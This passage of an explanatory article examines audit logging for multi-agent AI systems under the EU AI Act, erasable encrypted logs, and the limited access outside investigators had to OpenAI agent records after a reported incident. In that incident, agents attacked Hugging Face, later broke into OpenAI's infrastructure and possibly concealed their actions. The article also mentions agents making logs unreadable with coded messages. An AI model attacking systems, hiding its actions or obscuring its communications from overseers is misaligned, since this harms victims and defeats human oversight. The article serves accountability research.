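The reference to substantial modification matters for agents that adapt. Under the Act, a substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Suppose agents A and B replace their sentences with two-letter codes. This isn't a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the assessment. But if the provider didn't, and the codes make the log unreadable, it may well be one, because the system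 no longer offers the traceability that Article 12 requires. Providers therefore have a reason to describe in advance how their agents may change their communication, and to log each change with its protocol document.

The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, is the obvious place for such guidance, but under the Act a company can presume that it complies only if it follows a standard that the EU has recognized for that purpose. In the United States, the standards agency NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on agents' identity and security in February 2026. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* describes NIST's guidance as still in development, and advises companies meanwhile to give every autonomous agent a named owner,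 whom an auditor could then question, and credentials they can revoke quickly.

### Who is the deployer of a partner's agent?

The Act's definitions are easiest to apply to one system with one user. In the loan example, the bank is clearly the deployer of agent A. The data firm seems to be the one using agent B under its own authority, since it configures agent B, runs it and can switch it off. But the bank sends agent B requests and relies on the answers, so it might be the deployer of agent B instead.

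On that reading, the data firm has to keep logs only if agent B is itself part of a high-risk system. An agent that scores applicants would probably qualify, but one that translates their documents almost certainly wouldn't. The legal duty to keep logs can therefore end at the first partner whose job isn't high-risk, even if the bank rejected the applicant because of a mistranslation.

The bank's own records won't make up for this, because the bank can see agent B's answer through A2A but not how agent B arrived at it. In its contract with the data firm, the bank can require the firm to keep logs and set how long it must keep them and when it must hand them over. This is harder with partners that agent A finds while it works. The bank could restrict agent A to firms that have already accepted the bank's terms, but agent A would then have fewer partners to choose from.

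### When a complete log contains too much

A log detailed enough to settle the email case contains the payment history that the company should never have sent, so anyone who can read the log can see that history. Messages may also contain trade secrets, such as the instructions a company wrote for its agents or the prices a supplier offered.

EU data protection law lets companies keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. In many cases, it also gives people the right to have their data erased. That right has exceptions for data a company needs to meet a legal obligation or defend itself against a legal claim, so an applicant can't normally make the bank erase logs that the AI Act requires it to keep. But these exceptions apply only while the company needs the data for those purposes, and a company whose agents aren't high-risk can't rely on the AI Act for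 one.

Erasing an entry is exactly what an append-only log prevents, and with a hash chain the deletion also looks like tampering. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging only hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access controls. A company can combine this with encryption, so that it can erase a message without touching the log:

1. The recorder creates a new key and a long random number for each message.
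2. It hashes the message together with the random number, and writes the hash and the envelope to the permanent log.
3. It encrypts the message and the random number with the key, and saves the result in ordinary storage.
4. It puts the key in a separate key store, which releases keys according to the reader's role. An engineer might see only envelopes, while an auditor can open the messages of one disputed task.
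5. The key store logs every release. Ojewale and colleagues propose something similar for exported evidence, so that there is a second record of who inspected what.
6. When the company has to erase the message, it destroys the key and logs the date, the reason and the person who authorized it.

The company then has to find every copy of the key, but not every backup of the encrypted message. A key is 32 bytes, so the keys for a million messages take up about 32 megabytes. The envelope stays readable, and a customer number in it may still be personal data. The recorder should therefore use a random reference instead of the customer number, and keep the list that connects references to customers somewhere it can delete entries.

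### What the auditor loses with the key

After the company destroys a key, an auditor can still check the log's integrity and many rules about the order of events. Anything that depends on the wording is gone:

| Question about the email | Can the auditor still answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did agent B send it, and when? | Yes, from the envelope |
| Did a person approve it first? | Yes, if the permanent log records approvals |
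| Has anyone altered the log? | Yes, the hash chain is intact |
| Did it contain payment data? | Only if a check recorded the answer before the erasure |
| Is the customer's copy genuine? | Not from the hash, because the random number is gone |
| Would a different request have prevented the leak? | No, because a replay needs the original messages |

The company can reduce the loss by running its content checks first and keeping the results, such as "contains payment data: yes". This works only for questions that somebody thought of before the checks ran.

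Destroying keys also lets a company get rid of evidence in a way that looks legitimate. The company should suspend erasure for a task as soon as someone complains about the task, but an auditor may not want to rely on it to do so. The company could therefore divide each key into three shares, using a standard method that lets any two shares recover the key. It would keep one share and give the others to two independent custodians. Reading a message would then take two holders. Erasing one, even lawfully, would require two holders to delete their shares, because if only one did, the other two could still recover the key.

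### The access that METR and Redwood got

The investigation after the attack on Hugging Face is a detailed public example of outsiders reading a company's agent records. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, including which models took part, how their reasoning developed and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, how the behaviour arose in training, and the likely effect of OpenAI's remedies.

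METR had already published a proposal for investigations of this kind, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes. It asked for considerably more:

| What METR's proposal asked for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that most of the attackers ran on |
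| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a little activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, because the origin of the behaviour was out of scope |

OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the research model either. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times. It also raised their limit on model use from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR took no payment apart from the free model time.

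The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model. The published report says at the start that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

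*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express, adds that the investigators could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. This kept the data secure but made the investigators' report harder to check. Wijk and colleagues admit that they lost track of which agent had written one passage they quote. They also added an anecdote after leaving the offices, and couldn't confirm that the agent had gone through with its plan.

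### Was the investigation independent?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the newspaper that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure reveals more about how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work at OpenAI, rejected trade secrets as a reason to refuse outside access. She said that nuclear and aviation companies have secrets too, and outsiders still get access to their systems.

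Wijk and colleagues answer part of this criticism in a footnote. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say these considerations affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they say they stand by their substantive conclusions. Both they and OpenAI call the exercise an excellent precedent.

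The objection to the investigation's scope is sound. The investigation can't show why the agents behaved as they did or whether OpenAI has fixed the problem, and Wijk and colleagues don't claim that it can. The short visits also mattered, since the original agreement was for only two days. The investigators eventually had six, and one of them, Ajeya Cotra, said their view of the incident changed in big ways over that time. They learned about the agents' complex organization only on the last day.

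It is harder to say whether OpenAI's influence distorted what the investigators did publish. The report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, and the investigators could object publicly to an important redaction. But a reader can't tell which judgement calls, if any, they made differently to protect the relationship.

Companies have reasons to limit access. METR (2026) reported in August that someone had stolen a key for an AI company's models from a researcher's personal cloud machine. METR found no damage beyond that key and tightened its rules on where staff may keep credentials. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, AI companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to their competitors. In that pilot review, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which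 never left the building.

### How the terms have varied

Reviewers can accept strict limits on what they take away and still insist on saying what a company made them leave out. OpenAI's agreements differ widely on this point. METR (2025) had to submit its review of OpenAI's tests of an open model for approval, and said so at the top. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, under which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months.

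| Review | What OpenAI can remove | What the reviewers can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of an open model, 2025 | Anything, since it approves the text | That OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | Anything not public, beyond the scope and terms | Whether important redactions remain |
| Pilot review of monitoring, 2026 | Sensitive information | Nothing about the redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
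| Apollo's assessment, from November 2026 | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo's terms are the best of these for a reader, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal.

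Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to, and that Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms the article criticizes come from the published announcements. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

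All of these reviews took place because OpenAI agreed to them. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, told the New York Times that reporting such incidents was still voluntary, and he wants to make it mandatory. Article 21 of the EU's AI Act lets an authority that gives its reasons demand the logs that a provider of a high-risk system controls. The article doesn't give customers or partner companies that right, so they still need a contract, a court or an authority willing to request the logs.
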